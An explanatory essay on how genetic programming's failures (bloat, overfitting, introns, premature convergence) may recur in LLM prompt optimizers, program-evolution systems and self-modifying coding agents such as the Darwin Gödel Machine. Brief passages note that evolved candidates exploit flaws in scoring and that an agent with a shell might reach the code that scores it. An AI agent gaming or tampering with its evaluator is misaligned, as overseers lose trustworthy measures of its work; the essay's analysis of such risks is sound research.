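# What the Failures of Genetic Programming Predict for Self-Improving LLM Agents

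## The search loop shared by evolved programs and self-improving agents

Genetic programming (GP) evolves computer programs. It starts with a population of random programs, runs and scores each one, and builds the next population from randomly altered copies of the better ones. John Koza popularized the technique in the early 1990s. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) lists antennas, lens systems and quantum computing circuits among GP's products. GP researchers have also kept a long record of its failures. Evolved programs grow without improving, fit the cases used to score them but fail on others, exploit flaws in the scoring, and become very hard to read.

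In recent years researchers have built similar searches around large language models (LLMs). An LLM on its own only produces text. To make it an agent that can carry out tasks, developers add a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code that give the model instructions and act on its output. The model's weights stay fixed. Because a scaffold is itself text and code, a computer can search over scaffolds much as GP searches over programs, by editing one, scoring it and deciding whether to keep it. How much of GP's record applies to these systems depends on how closely the parts of the two searches match.

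### One generation of genetic programming

Standard GP stores each program as a tree. In the tree for max(x + x, x + 3y), the function max is at the root, the additions and the multiplication are below it, and the variables and constants are the leaves. The user chooses the permitted functions and leaves in advance, and the search can combine only those. The search determines the size and shape of the tree and changes both as it runs.

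The system scores each program by running it on a set of fitness cases, each consisting of an input and a way to score the output. It then picks parents, usually by tournament, in which it draws a few programs at random and takes the best. Only the ranking matters, so one outstanding program cannot dominate the next generation, and a mediocre program can still become a parent.

Two variation operators make most of the new programs. Subtree crossover copies both parents, picks a random node in each, and replaces the branch below the first node with the branch below the second. Subtree mutation picks a random node and replaces the branch there with a new, randomly generated one. Neither operator uses information about what the program does or why it scored as it did.

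In *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008) work through a generation small enough to follow by hand. The target is the curve x² + x + 1 between −1 and 1. A program's score is the sum of its absolute errors over 21 fitness cases, which are values of x spaced 0.1 apart, so lower is better. The first population holds four random programs, equivalent to x + 1 (error 7.7), x² + 1 (11.0), the constant 2 (17.98) and x (28.7).

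The next generation also has four members. The system copies x + 1 across unchanged. It mutates the program for the constant 2 by replacing the leaf that holds the 2 with a randomly grown branch, in this case x divided by x. The mutated program returns 1, and its error falls from 17.98 to 11.0. A crossover between x + 1 and x produces another program equivalent to x, which is no improvement. The last crossover takes x² + 1, stored as x·x + 1, and replaces one of the two x leaves with the branch x + 1 from the other parent. The child, x·(x + 1) + 1, multiplies out to the target exactly, so the run stops.

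Poli and colleagues note that real runs do not finish in one step, but the example resembles them in other ways. The search found the answer by chance, since no step examined what was wrong with x² + 1. The programs also contained surplus code from the start. The tree for x + 1 is really (x + 1) − 0, and the tree for x multiplies x by −1 − (−2), which equals 1. The score measures only error, so the extra branches did not worsen those programs' scores.

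A practical run is much larger. Poli and colleagues recommend a population of at least 500, usually for ten to fifty generations, with crossover making about 90% of the children and mutation about 1%. Such a run scores thousands of programs at least. They estimate total running time as the product of the number of runs, generations, programs, fitness cases and the average program size. Larger programs take longer to score even when they are no better, and many GP systems cap the size or depth of the trees.

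### Prompt optimizers and program search

A prompt optimizer is a program that rewrites a prompt repeatedly and keeps versions that score well. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present one that works on systems made of several LLM calls, each with its own prompt. One call might write a search query, for instance, and a later call might compose an answer from what the search returned. The user supplies example tasks and a scoring function, and GEPA divides the tasks into a feedback set and a validation set. One cycle then runs like this:

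1. GEPA samples a parent from its pool of candidates, favouring those that hold the top score on individual validation tasks.
2. It runs the parent on a minibatch, a small random draw from the feedback set, and records the full trace: the model's inputs, reasoning and outputs, along with any text from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message.
3. It shows a second LLM the current prompt for one of the calls, with the traces and scores. That model works out which instructions helped or hurt and writes a new prompt.
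4. It runs the new version on the same minibatch and discards it unless the average score has gone up.
5. It scores a surviving version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA can also merge two candidates, which is its version of crossover. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the best validation average. Validation scores also determine which candidates become parents, so the validation set is part of the search and not a held-out set, which would be used only to check the result. Agrawal and colleagues report their final figures on separate test questions.

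For a question-answering task, GEPA rewrote a one-line prompt, which told the model to produce a query from two input fields, into a long brief under several headings, with an explanation of what the first search usually misses and a warning against paraphrasing the original question. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average. It used up to 35 times fewer rollouts, which are scored runs of the system on a single task.

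Program search applies the loop to an algorithm. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which the user marks the blocks of code that may change and writes a function called evaluate that returns one or more scores. The system draws a parent program from a database, along with a few other programs as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. An LLM replies with edits as search-and-replace blocks. The system applies the edits, runs evaluate on the child program and stores the result. The user can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that a faulty program fails before the harder ones run. A separate LLM call can grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity.

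The database plays the role of GP's population. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes how such a database ranks programs by measures like score or diversity and deletes some when it is full. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single function of ten to twenty lines using millions of LLM samples, whereas AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Its best-known early result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had stood since 1969.

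The design has spread quickly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve as open-source systems that followed it, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes a version for customers, who supply working code and the metrics for improving it. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) finds the same four stages in all existing systems of this type: a stored population, a choice of parents, generation by an LLM, and evaluation. GP has the same stages, except that it generates programs without an LLM.

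### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A self-modifying agent edits its own scaffold and keeps some of the edited versions. Later work in this area usually starts from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the DGM tests each rewrite on a coding benchmark instead. Zhang and colleagues reason that changing an agent's code is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself.

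The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, which contains real issues from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task when its changes to the project's code pass tests the agent has not seen. The search began with one deliberately plain agent, which had a frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each of 80 iterations then produced one new agent.

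**Choosing a parent.** The DGM keeps an archive, a store of earlier candidates from which it can draw new parents. If agent i solves a fraction αᵢ of its tasks and already has nᵢ children that can still edit code, its weight in the draw is

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

and its chance of selection is wᵢ divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rewards a high score, and the second shifts attention to agents the search has not yet tried much. An agent at 50% with no children has weight 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent at 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are nearly level. No agent's chance drops to zero unless it reaches a perfect score.

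In the implementation, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, analyses the parent's benchmark logs, although Zhang and colleagues describe the parent as doing this itself. o1 receives the parent's source code, the log of a task the parent failed, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It must then propose one improvement that is not specific to that task and write it up as a feature request.

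**Editing the code.** The parent receives the request and implements it in a copy of its own codebase, which becomes the child. In the SWE-bench run, one edit made the agent check its answer and try again, up to three times, if it had changed nothing or only test files. Other edits let it view a range of lines or replace a single passage, where the original tool could handle only whole files.

**Testing in stages.** The child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. All 60 come from two projects, Django and Sphinx. A child that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140, for 200 in total. The stages save money, since 60 tasks cost about $350.

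A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it doesn't outperform its parent or any other agent. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of agents met this standard. The rule is deliberately lenient. The lineage that led to the best final agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. Agents are not allowed to edit the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

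Over the 80 iterations, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Among openly available, human-designed agents whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked, the best scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. The DGM run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. These 2025 results used a model from October 2024, so they show how much the search added to one fixed model but are weak evidence of what coding agents can do now. The final agent also kept an advantage, of varying size, when Zhang and colleagues tested it with other models and on a second benchmark.

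To test how much of the rise came from self-improvement itself, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, so better agents never used their skill to produce the next one. It reached 39.0%. By that comparison, ordinary evolutionary search with an LLM as the variation operator was enough for 19 of the 30 points, and self-reference accounts for the other 11. A version without the archive, which always edited the latest working agent, reached only 23.0%. The exact split deserves little weight because runs this expensive are hard to repeat, but the archive, the part closest to classical evolutionary search, clearly mattered a lot.

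Later systems have kept the outline of this loop and changed particular parts. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so their system picks parents by their descendants' results. It also decides separately when to make new agents and when to test existing ones, so it can stop testing a new agent that keeps failing. It beat the DGM on SWE-bench Verified with less than half the computing time.

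The DGM uses a fixed, hand-designed step to decide what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable by letting agents rewrite both the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes the next rewrite. This extended the method beyond coding to reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. Parent selection and evaluation stayed fixed in the main experiments, and the paper states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

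Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, changed the evidence used to make each edit. An agent can compare its own runs on several tasks, or study how an agent from another branch of the archive handled a task that the first agent failed. In the second operation, which they call hybridization, the failing agent adapts the other agent's idea to its own codebase. No code passes between the two agents, whereas GP crossover would exchange code directly. With the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the search raised the score on Polyglot, a coding benchmark in six languages, from 50.8% to 93.3%.

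### Which faults should recur

People who build these systems have pointed out limits to their resemblance to GP. *Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (2024) describes a general algorithm in which an LLM carries out every evolutionary step, and calls it quite dissimilar to GP, in part because it handles code as text rather than as a tree. The table compares the corresponding parts.

| Part of the loop | Tree-based GP | GEPA, AlphaEvolve and the DGM | What differs |
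|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | A tree of any size, built from a small fixed set of functions and leaves | A prompt, marked blocks of code, or an agent's whole codebase, also of variable length | The newer candidates use a general language, and an agent's code can run shell commands |
| Variation | Random crossover and mutation of subtrees | An LLM's edit, based on scores, logs or earlier programs | The edit has a purpose, and the LLM brings habits from its training |
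| Choice of parents | Chance weighted towards better scores | Chance weighted towards better scores, often with an allowance for variety | Little |
| Survival | Children replace the previous generation | GEPA requires a better minibatch score; AlphaEvolve prunes its database; the DGM keeps every working agent | Old candidates remain available as parents for much longer |
| Evaluator | Fitness cases and an error measure | Benchmark tasks or a scoring function, sometimes with an LLM as judge | Details of the evaluation also go to a model that writes or proposes the edits |
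| Scale | Thousands of cheap candidates or more | From dozens of candidates to thousands, each expensive | Selection has fewer candidates to choose among |

The evaluator row matters because, in GEPA and the DGM, information about the particular test cases can reach a candidate through the edits themselves, without many rounds of selection. In GP, the score influences the next generation only by determining which programs breed. GEPA also gives the evaluator's output to the model that writes the next version. The DGM gives that output, including private tests, to a separate model that proposes the change, and the agent that edits the code receives only the resulting request.

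The argument for using GP's record as a forecast depends on what the two loops have in common. Lissovoi and Oliveto name two complications that separate GP from ordinary evolutionary optimization. Its programs vary in length, and it can rarely test them on every possible input, so it must rely on a limited sample. Both complications also apply to the LLM systems. An agent's codebase can grow with each edit, and the DGM used sixty tasks from two projects to estimate coding ability. Faults that follow only from selecting variable-length programs on a limited set of tests should therefore recur, whatever makes the edits, while faults that depend on blind variation may not.

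Overfitting, which means scoring better on the cases used for selection than on new cases of the same kind, seems likely to recur in self-improving agents. Selection cannot distinguish between two programs with equal scores on the cases it uses, even if one of them fails on all others. This is true however the programs were produced. It is less clear whether bloat, the growth of programs without a matching gain in fitness, will also recur. One explanation that Poli and colleagues discuss is that subtree crossover causes bloat by producing a lopsided mix of program sizes, with far too many very short programs. An LLM does not swap random subtrees, so any bloat in prompts or agent code would need a different explanation.

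Only the first half of the argument makes a prediction that evidence can contradict. If selection on a small benchmark turned out not to produce overfitting, the analogy with GP would be seriously weakened. The second half just withdraws a prediction. A fault can disappear along with blind variation or return for a new reason, such as a model's tendency to add instructions, and neither outcome would refute it. Some faults also have no close precedent in GP. For example, an agent with a shell may be able to reach the code that scores it, which a tree built from four arithmetic operations cannot do.

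The argument also does not predict how severe a recurring fault will be. A search that tries 80 agents applies far less selection than one that tries 25,000 programs. Selection can keep only the changes that the search generates, so if an LLM rarely proposes a certain kind of bad edit, the resulting fault may stay rare even where the evaluator would reward it.

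## How an LLM's edits differ from random mutation

Subtree mutation changes a program without regard to whether the result makes sense. An LLM takes the whole program as input and usually returns code that runs, but its training also strongly biases it toward particular ways of writing code. In 2026, several groups measured how such biases affect a search.

### Mutation with no selection

The cleanest way to study a mutation operator is to remove selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (*Mutation Without Variation*, 2026) gave an LLM a program, asked for a mutated version, accepted any valid result, and repeated the step 300 times. They didn't score the programs, so any pattern in the resulting chain comes from the model and its prompt.

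The programs steer an agent around a grid. Their language has only three control-flow operators, three Boolean operators, four sensor tests, three directions and four actions. One small program in it is

`IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)`

which turns the agent left if there is a wall ahead and otherwise moves it forward. To separate changes of structure from changes of detail, Gurkan and colleagues reduced every program to a skeleton, in which general labels replace the particular tests, directions and actions. The skeleton of this program is

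`IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)`

Changing TURN_LEFT to TURN_RIGHT makes a new program with the same skeleton, which close to 200 programs share. Replacing MOVE_FORWARD with a second IF makes a new skeleton.

In the main experiment, Gurkan and colleagues ran 150 chains with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. For comparison, they ran another 150 chains of ordinary subtree mutation from the same starting programs. The random chains each visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons, while the median LLM chain visited about 10 skeletons. 87% of the LLM chains visited fewer than 20 skeletons, so over 93% of the mutations in those chains led to a skeleton the chain had already visited.

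Gurkan and colleagues use the term "attractor" for a region where chains settle. Within an attractor, a chain often runs in short cycles. For example, an LLM might change TURN_LEFT to TURN_RIGHT and then, given the new program, change it back. One chain in the paper spent most of its 300 steps alternating between two programs. Among skeletons, the most common cycle was a self-loop, in which the mutation left the structure unchanged. Each prompt contained only the current program, so the model had no record of the chain's earlier programs.

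The prompt's wording mattered a great deal. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 skeletons over 30 repeated chains, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140, about as many as random mutation. The effects of wording were hard to predict. From the smallest starting program, five prompts for slight, minor or small changes each produced just 4 programs, but one for "minor but meaningful" changes produced 41.

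Variety also differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs with a single skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 225 skeletons, more than the random baseline. Reasoning increased variety in both models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without it. They ran only one chain per pairing of model and prompt, so the ranking of models is tentative, but the range is wide enough to show that an LLM does not always converge.

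The comparison with GP also has limits. Gurkan and colleagues capped the baseline's trees at a depth of four, to keep them about as large as the LLM's programs and to stop growth alone from inflating the count of new programs. The figure of 143 skeletons is therefore for random mutation of small trees. The language is tiny, and models have seen far more Python than anything like it. Many of the 50 prompts asked for small changes, which a model can make by swapping one word, whereas subtree mutation received no such instruction. Programs with the same skeleton can also behave very differently, so a search that scored them might still make progress with an operator that produces few skeletons.

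### Edits in full search runs

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from scored searches. Its dataset, EvoTrace, holds the complete records of 121 runs of 100 iterations each, including every program, prompt and score. The runs cover four frameworks (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, EvoX and GEPA, which here edits code instead of prompts), five models and 16 tasks. Six tasks are mathematical problems in Python, and ten are programming-contest problems in C++.

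For each edit, Pelleriti and colleagues checked whether the added lines matched lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier. In the median run, about 30% of added lines did, and a deleted line typically came back after five iterations. One run was on the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. An edit changed a setting called the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, and the old line came back within five iterations. A later edit deleted it again, and it returned five iterations after that.

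The main text describes the repeated lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes lines in which only a number differs and lines that contain only comments or spaces. The share of exact copies must therefore be lower. The rate rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs, though some rise is to be expected because the stock of deleted lines that a new line could match keeps growing. Still, the pattern appeared in all four frameworks and with all five models, so ordinary programming languages, scores and selection do not prevent an LLM from reintroducing deleted code.

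**Types of edit.** An LLM judge labelled each edit with one or more of nine types. Changes to a numerical setting were the most common, but three other types were the most likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a gain among edits with a given label by the odds among all other edits. The ratio was 3.58 for adding or removing an external library, 1.61 for making the code faster and 1.55 for replacing a core part of the algorithm.

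The library figure is the least reliable of the three, because only 104 edits had that label and the judge agreed poorly with a human annotator on it, though their overall agreement was good. At least some of the tuning was useful, since changes to numerical settings were 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general.

**Tuning without an LLM.** If so many edits change numbers, an ordinary optimizer might do that part of the work more efficiently. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and asked an LLM once to list their adjustable constants and give each a range. They then used Bayesian optimization, a standard method, to test 24 combinations of values, the first 8 random and the other 16 chosen by modelling the results so far. The rest of the program stayed fixed.

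Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. Among 15 programs from mathematical tasks, tuning matched or beat the original run's best score on 13. In the most extreme case, a Heilbronn run had finished at 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886. On these tasks, the LLM's later edits added little that a low-compute numerical search could not. The result is weaker evidence about tasks where the score depends on few constants, or about prompts, which may have none.

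Pelleriti and colleagues also took 36 notable steps from the runs and, for each one, gave an LLM the same prompt that had produced it and sampled 10 new answers. The new programs nearly always ran, and almost none was identical to the original. The median new program scored 76% as high as the original. The researchers conclude that a gain is broadly reproducible even though the particular program is not.

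That conclusion is somewhat generous, because the ratio compares a replay with the original child, not with its parent. If the parent scored 0.9 times as high as the child, a replay at 0.76 would be worse than the parent. The safer reading is that a prompt defines a range of likely programs, and a record-setting program is a lucky draw from the upper part of that range. A successful random mutation also depends on luck, but it is mostly the luck of finding a change that works at all.

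### Premature convergence

In GP, premature convergence means that a population loses its variety before it finds a good solution. Selection is the main cause, because better programs leave more copies. After some generations, most of the population descends from a few ancestors, and crossover between near-identical parents produces more programs like them. Random mutation counteracts this convergence by adding branches that the population lacks, and it kept doing so for all 300 steps of the experiment by Gurkan and colleagues.

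An LLM can make a population less diverse even without selection, because the edits it proposes are too similar. In genetic programming, a user whose population has converged can raise the mutation rate. But if an LLM has an unhelpful prompt, more mutation may only add more of the similar edits that caused the problem.

An LLM's search can also stall because of what is in its prompt, a cause that GP does not have. In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied searches for an equation that fits a set of data. Runs that failed to find a good equation in the first few iterations tended to stay stuck. They hypothesize that later prompts fill up with summaries of earlier attempts, most of them failures, and that the model then proposes variations on those attempts when it should try something else. Over ten runs of OpenEvolve, each with 1,000 iterations, the error in the worst run was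 more than a thousand times that in the best. When progress stalls, their own system can return to an earlier state and clear the recent history from the prompt. Subtree mutation doesn't need this step because it never receives any history.

A narrow search can still succeed. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 models on eight tasks, two of which were prompt optimization. The novelty of a model's candidates was almost unrelated to its final score. The frequency with which it set a new best was a much better predictor, and explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's skill at the task without any search. The most successful models stayed close to good solutions and made many small improvements. When they replaced some of a strong model's edits with those of a model worse at small improvements, results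 fell sharply on route planning and bin packing, and less consistently on prompt optimization.

Zhang and colleagues contrast this steady progress with classical evolutionary search, where rare jumps separate long plateaus. They used models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 period, and the EvoTrace runs, which used newer models, look more like classical search. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the typical run as one large jump followed by a plateau. The two findings are compatible if steady refinement distinguishes the better optimizers and most runs don't achieve it. In either case, variety among candidates is a poor measure of whether an LLM search is working well.

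### Evolution against repeated sampling

Because an LLM brings so much knowledge to each edit, it might find equally good programs without the rest of the loop. One can test this by asking it for many programs from scratch and keeping the best. This method is a serious rival to evolution when an LLM writes the programs, though it rarely is in GP, where it would amount to generating random trees.

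Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave each method a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A second baseline showed the model a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that had run without errors, whatever their scores. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the result on any single problem is weak evidence.

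AlphaEvolve and all three methods lowered one of the bounds from 0.3523 to 0.3521. In a further experiment, Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. The researchers' choice of search space improved the bound far more than the choice of search method did.

Sampling did worse on machine-learning competitions, where solutions are longer programs. Independent sampling matched AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on only two of ten. The baseline that was given earlier programs matched AIDE on six, so access to working code helped even without selection by score.

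Differences in token use complicate all such comparisons. A prompt that asks for an edit usually contains the current program and part of the archive, so each new candidate uses far more tokens than an attempt from scratch. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) report that a candidate from an evolutionary run uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample uses 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution roughly six times as many tokens.

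Oved and colleagues reanalysed 600 runs, covering three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with equal token budgets, and discounted programs that had exploited flaws in the scoring. Evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of method and task, including one where it was slightly behind. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23% to 28%. They explain that editing a good program on this problem keeps producing improvements for a long time. They also point out that their margins are lower bounds, because at the largest budget they could compare, sampling had almost stopped improving and evolution had not. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, had already found that the ranking of evolutionary methods can change with the budget, so a comparison at one budget is weak evidence about results at other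 budgets.

Other groups have found clearer benefits from repeated editing. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) used small open models on three geometry problems to compare a single batch of samples with runs that always edited the best program so far. With 128 calls to the model, editing scored up to 0.119 higher, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The objection about tokens has less force here, because each prompt held only one earlier program and the amount of computation hardly depended on how the calls were arranged. However, the comparison favours editing in another way, because the editing score is the best from several ways of dividing the calls into rounds, chosen after the results were known.

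Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested the same rule of always editing the current best solution. With equal numbers of model responses, it beat repeated sampling on packing circles into a square and on an Erdős problem about overlapping functions, and tied on a third problem. On the Erdős problem, they also tried more varied parents, separate subpopulations and several other mechanisms, but none improved the results significantly. GP practice suggests that a population of one would work poorly. An LLM seems to manage with one on some problems because each edit can draw on ideas from outside the population.

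A smaller comparison in *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), where every method generated 200 programs, shows how noisy these results can be. On one task, a single ShinkaEvolve run did 1.15 times as well as independent sampling and 1.23 times as well as two runs of half the length. The two shorter runs therefore did worse than independent sampling, which involves no evolution, and that is hard to explain except by chance.

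The evidence suggests that repeated editing helps when good solutions take many steps to build, and adds little when a fresh attempt already comes close. It is unclear which case applies to self-modifying agents. Both reduced versions of the DGM described earlier still built on earlier edits, so neither shows what independent changes to the first agent would have achieved. Other studies rarely include such a control either. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which ran a random search with an equal budget.

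### Which GP findings lose their premise

GP's advice on population size and the number of children per parent is doubtful when an LLM makes the edits. Xing and colleagues note that the theory behind such advice assumes random mutation, but an LLM's edits are strongly biased. For the same reason, it is doubtful that mutation will keep supplying variety. Premature convergence remains a risk, but the model and the prompt can now cause it, as well as selection.

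Some findings from genetic programming depend on candidates being selected by an imperfect score, and that condition still holds even when an LLM only samples programs repeatedly, with no evolutionary loop. If someone draws 8,000 independent programs and keeps the one with the best score, that program may have won because of a quirk in the test cases or a flaw in the scoring code.

Faults that build up gradually are harder to predict, because they need long lines of descent. In GP, a program can be the product of dozens of generations. In EvoTrace, the best program at the end of a run was typically only six edits from the starting program on mathematical tasks and four on contest problems, which leaves few steps for surplus code to accumulate. But one LLM edit can add a hundred lines, while a subtree mutation in a small tree adds a handful of nodes.

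## Why evolved programs grow without getting better

In the early 1990s, GP researchers noticed that average program size often stayed level for some generations and then rose sharply, while scores barely changed. They called this bloat. It slows runs and uses up memory. There is still no single accepted theory of its cause, but researchers know exactly how selection changes average size, and most of the proposed explanations lead to testable predictions.

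### What counts as bloat

Growth counts as bloat only when fitness does not rise to match it. GP runs usually start with small random programs, which may be too small to fit all the fitness cases. In the earlier curve-fitting example, the solution x·(x + 1) + 1 has seven nodes, so a population of three-node programs would have to grow to reach it.

*A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (Dabhi and Chaudhary, 2012) describes two ways to measure bloat. The first compares the growth in average program size since generation zero with the improvement in average fitness since then. If the average program has grown from 20 nodes to 200 and the average error has fallen by 5%, most of the growth is bloat. This measure assumes that generation zero has no bloat, although its random programs can contain surplus code. The second subtracts the complexity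 of the target solution from that of the evolved one, so it works only on test problems with a known solution.

### An intron in a small tree

An intron is code in an evolved program that can be removed without changing what the program does. This tree contains a large one:

```
        +
       / \
      x   ×
         / \
        /   \
       −     +
      / \   / \
     x   x ×   1
          / \
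         3   x
```

The tree computes x + (x − x)·(3x + 1). Since x − x is always zero, the product is always zero and the program returns x. A single leaf would do the same, so ten of the eleven nodes are unnecessary.

Some of the ten nodes are safer to change than others. Because the program multiplies 3x + 1 by zero, any other branch could replace it without affecting the output. But if an edit turns x − x into x − 1, the program computes x + (x − 1)·(3x + 1), and the branch now affects the output. Kubalík, in *Genetic Programming & Bloat*, calls the part that produces the zero an invalidator and the code it switches off inviable code. Surplus code can also be fully active. For example, four nested NOTs cancel out, but removing one reverses the result.

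Bloat is a trend over generations and is distinct from introns, which are parts of individual programs. A population can carry introns without its programs getting longer, and programs can also grow by adding code that changes their output without improving their score.

### How selection changes average size

Suppose a program's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness, with higher fitness better. Call the programs' sizes sᵢ and their fitnesses fᵢ. Program i then has a selection probability of fᵢ divided by the sum of all the fitnesses, so the expected size of a parent is

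Σ sᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ = mean(s·f) / mean(f)

Subtracting the current mean size gives the expected change:

[mean(s·f) − mean(s)·mean(f)] / mean(f) = Cov(s, f) / mean(f)

The covariance, Cov(s, f), is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter and negative when smaller ones do.

Crossover does not alter this result if it is symmetric, meaning that it picks cut points the same way in both parents. A child's size is that of its first parent, minus the branch removed, plus the branch inserted from the second parent. Both parents are chosen in the same way, so the two branches have the same average size. Individual children may be much larger or smaller than their parents, but the expected average size stays the same.

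Take four programs:

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2/12 |
| 5 | 3 | 3/12 |
| 7 | 3 | 3/12 |
| 9 | 4 | 4/12 |

The mean size is 6 and the mean fitness is 3. The smallest program is 3 below the mean size and 1 below the mean fitness, so the product of its deviations is 3. The largest program is above both means by the same amounts, so its product is also 3. The middle two have average fitness and contribute nothing. The covariance is therefore 6/4 = 1.5, and the expected growth is 1.5/3 = 0.5 nodes per generation. The selection chances give the same result, since the expected size of a parent is (3×2 + 5×3 + 7×3 + 9×4)/12 = 6.5, which is 0.5 above the mean.

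The same reasoning applies to other selection rules, though the probabilities differ. Suppose the system instead holds a tournament, drawing two of these programs at random, with replacement, and keeping the fitter. The expected size of a parent is then 7.125 nodes, so the average program size grows by 1.125 nodes. This is more than twice the growth under the previous rule, because the tournament favours the best program more strongly.

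*Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming* (Poli and McPhee, 2008) rewrites GP's equation for average program size to show its direct relationship to Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection changes the average of a trait. The full theorem has a second term for changes between parent and child, which is zero on average under symmetric crossover. If a variation operator usually adds more code than it removes, programs can grow even when size and fitness are unrelated.

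The equation doesn't explain why size and fitness become correlated. It also holds for useful growth, where larger programs are fitter because they solve more of the problem. A theory of bloat has to explain why larger programs keep an advantage when their extra code does nothing useful.

### Explanations based on introns

**Hitchhiking.** Genetic algorithms evolve strings, usually of fixed length, and a useless stretch of string can spread because it sits next to a useful one. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, report that Walter Tackett found the same effect in GP in 1994. When crossover copies a useful branch, it can also copy the introns attached to it. Tackett also found that average growth was proportional to the strength of selection, and that bloat disappeared when selection ignored fitness.

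The hitchhiking theory predicts that surplus code will survive as long as it does no harm. That alone does not explain steady growth, because the same program without the surplus code would score equally well. If surplus code is attached to good programs only by chance, it could just as easily be attached to bad ones in the next run. For programs to keep growing, some other effect must make the covariance between size and fitness positive generation after generation.

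**Defence against crossover.** Most crossovers that change a program's behaviour make it worse. In the tree above, a cut at any of the five nodes of 3x + 1 is harmless, so the chance of a harmless cut is at least 5 in 11. If that branch had 94 nodes, the chance would be at least 94%. The larger program has the same score as the smaller one, but its children are less likely to lose fitness, so more of its descendants remain after another generation.

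This theory predicts more growth when edits do more damage. Banzhaf and Bakurov tested two settings on five real-world regression datasets, one with 80% crossover and 20% mutation and the other with the rates reversed. They expected more bloat with more crossover but found the opposite. They attribute this to mutation being more destructive, so programs benefited more from protection. That fits the theory, but the faster growth could also have come from mutation inserting random branches that were larger on average than the ones they replaced. The experiment did not separate these two causes, but its results are evidence against crossover being the only source of bloat.

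The protection has a cost as well. If most edits land in code that has no effect, fewer of them can improve the program.

**Removal bias** arises because inactive code tends to sit low in the tree, where branches are small. A crossover is harmless only if it cuts inside that code, so harmless crossovers usually remove only a small branch. The branch inserted in its place can come from anywhere in the other parent, so it may be larger.

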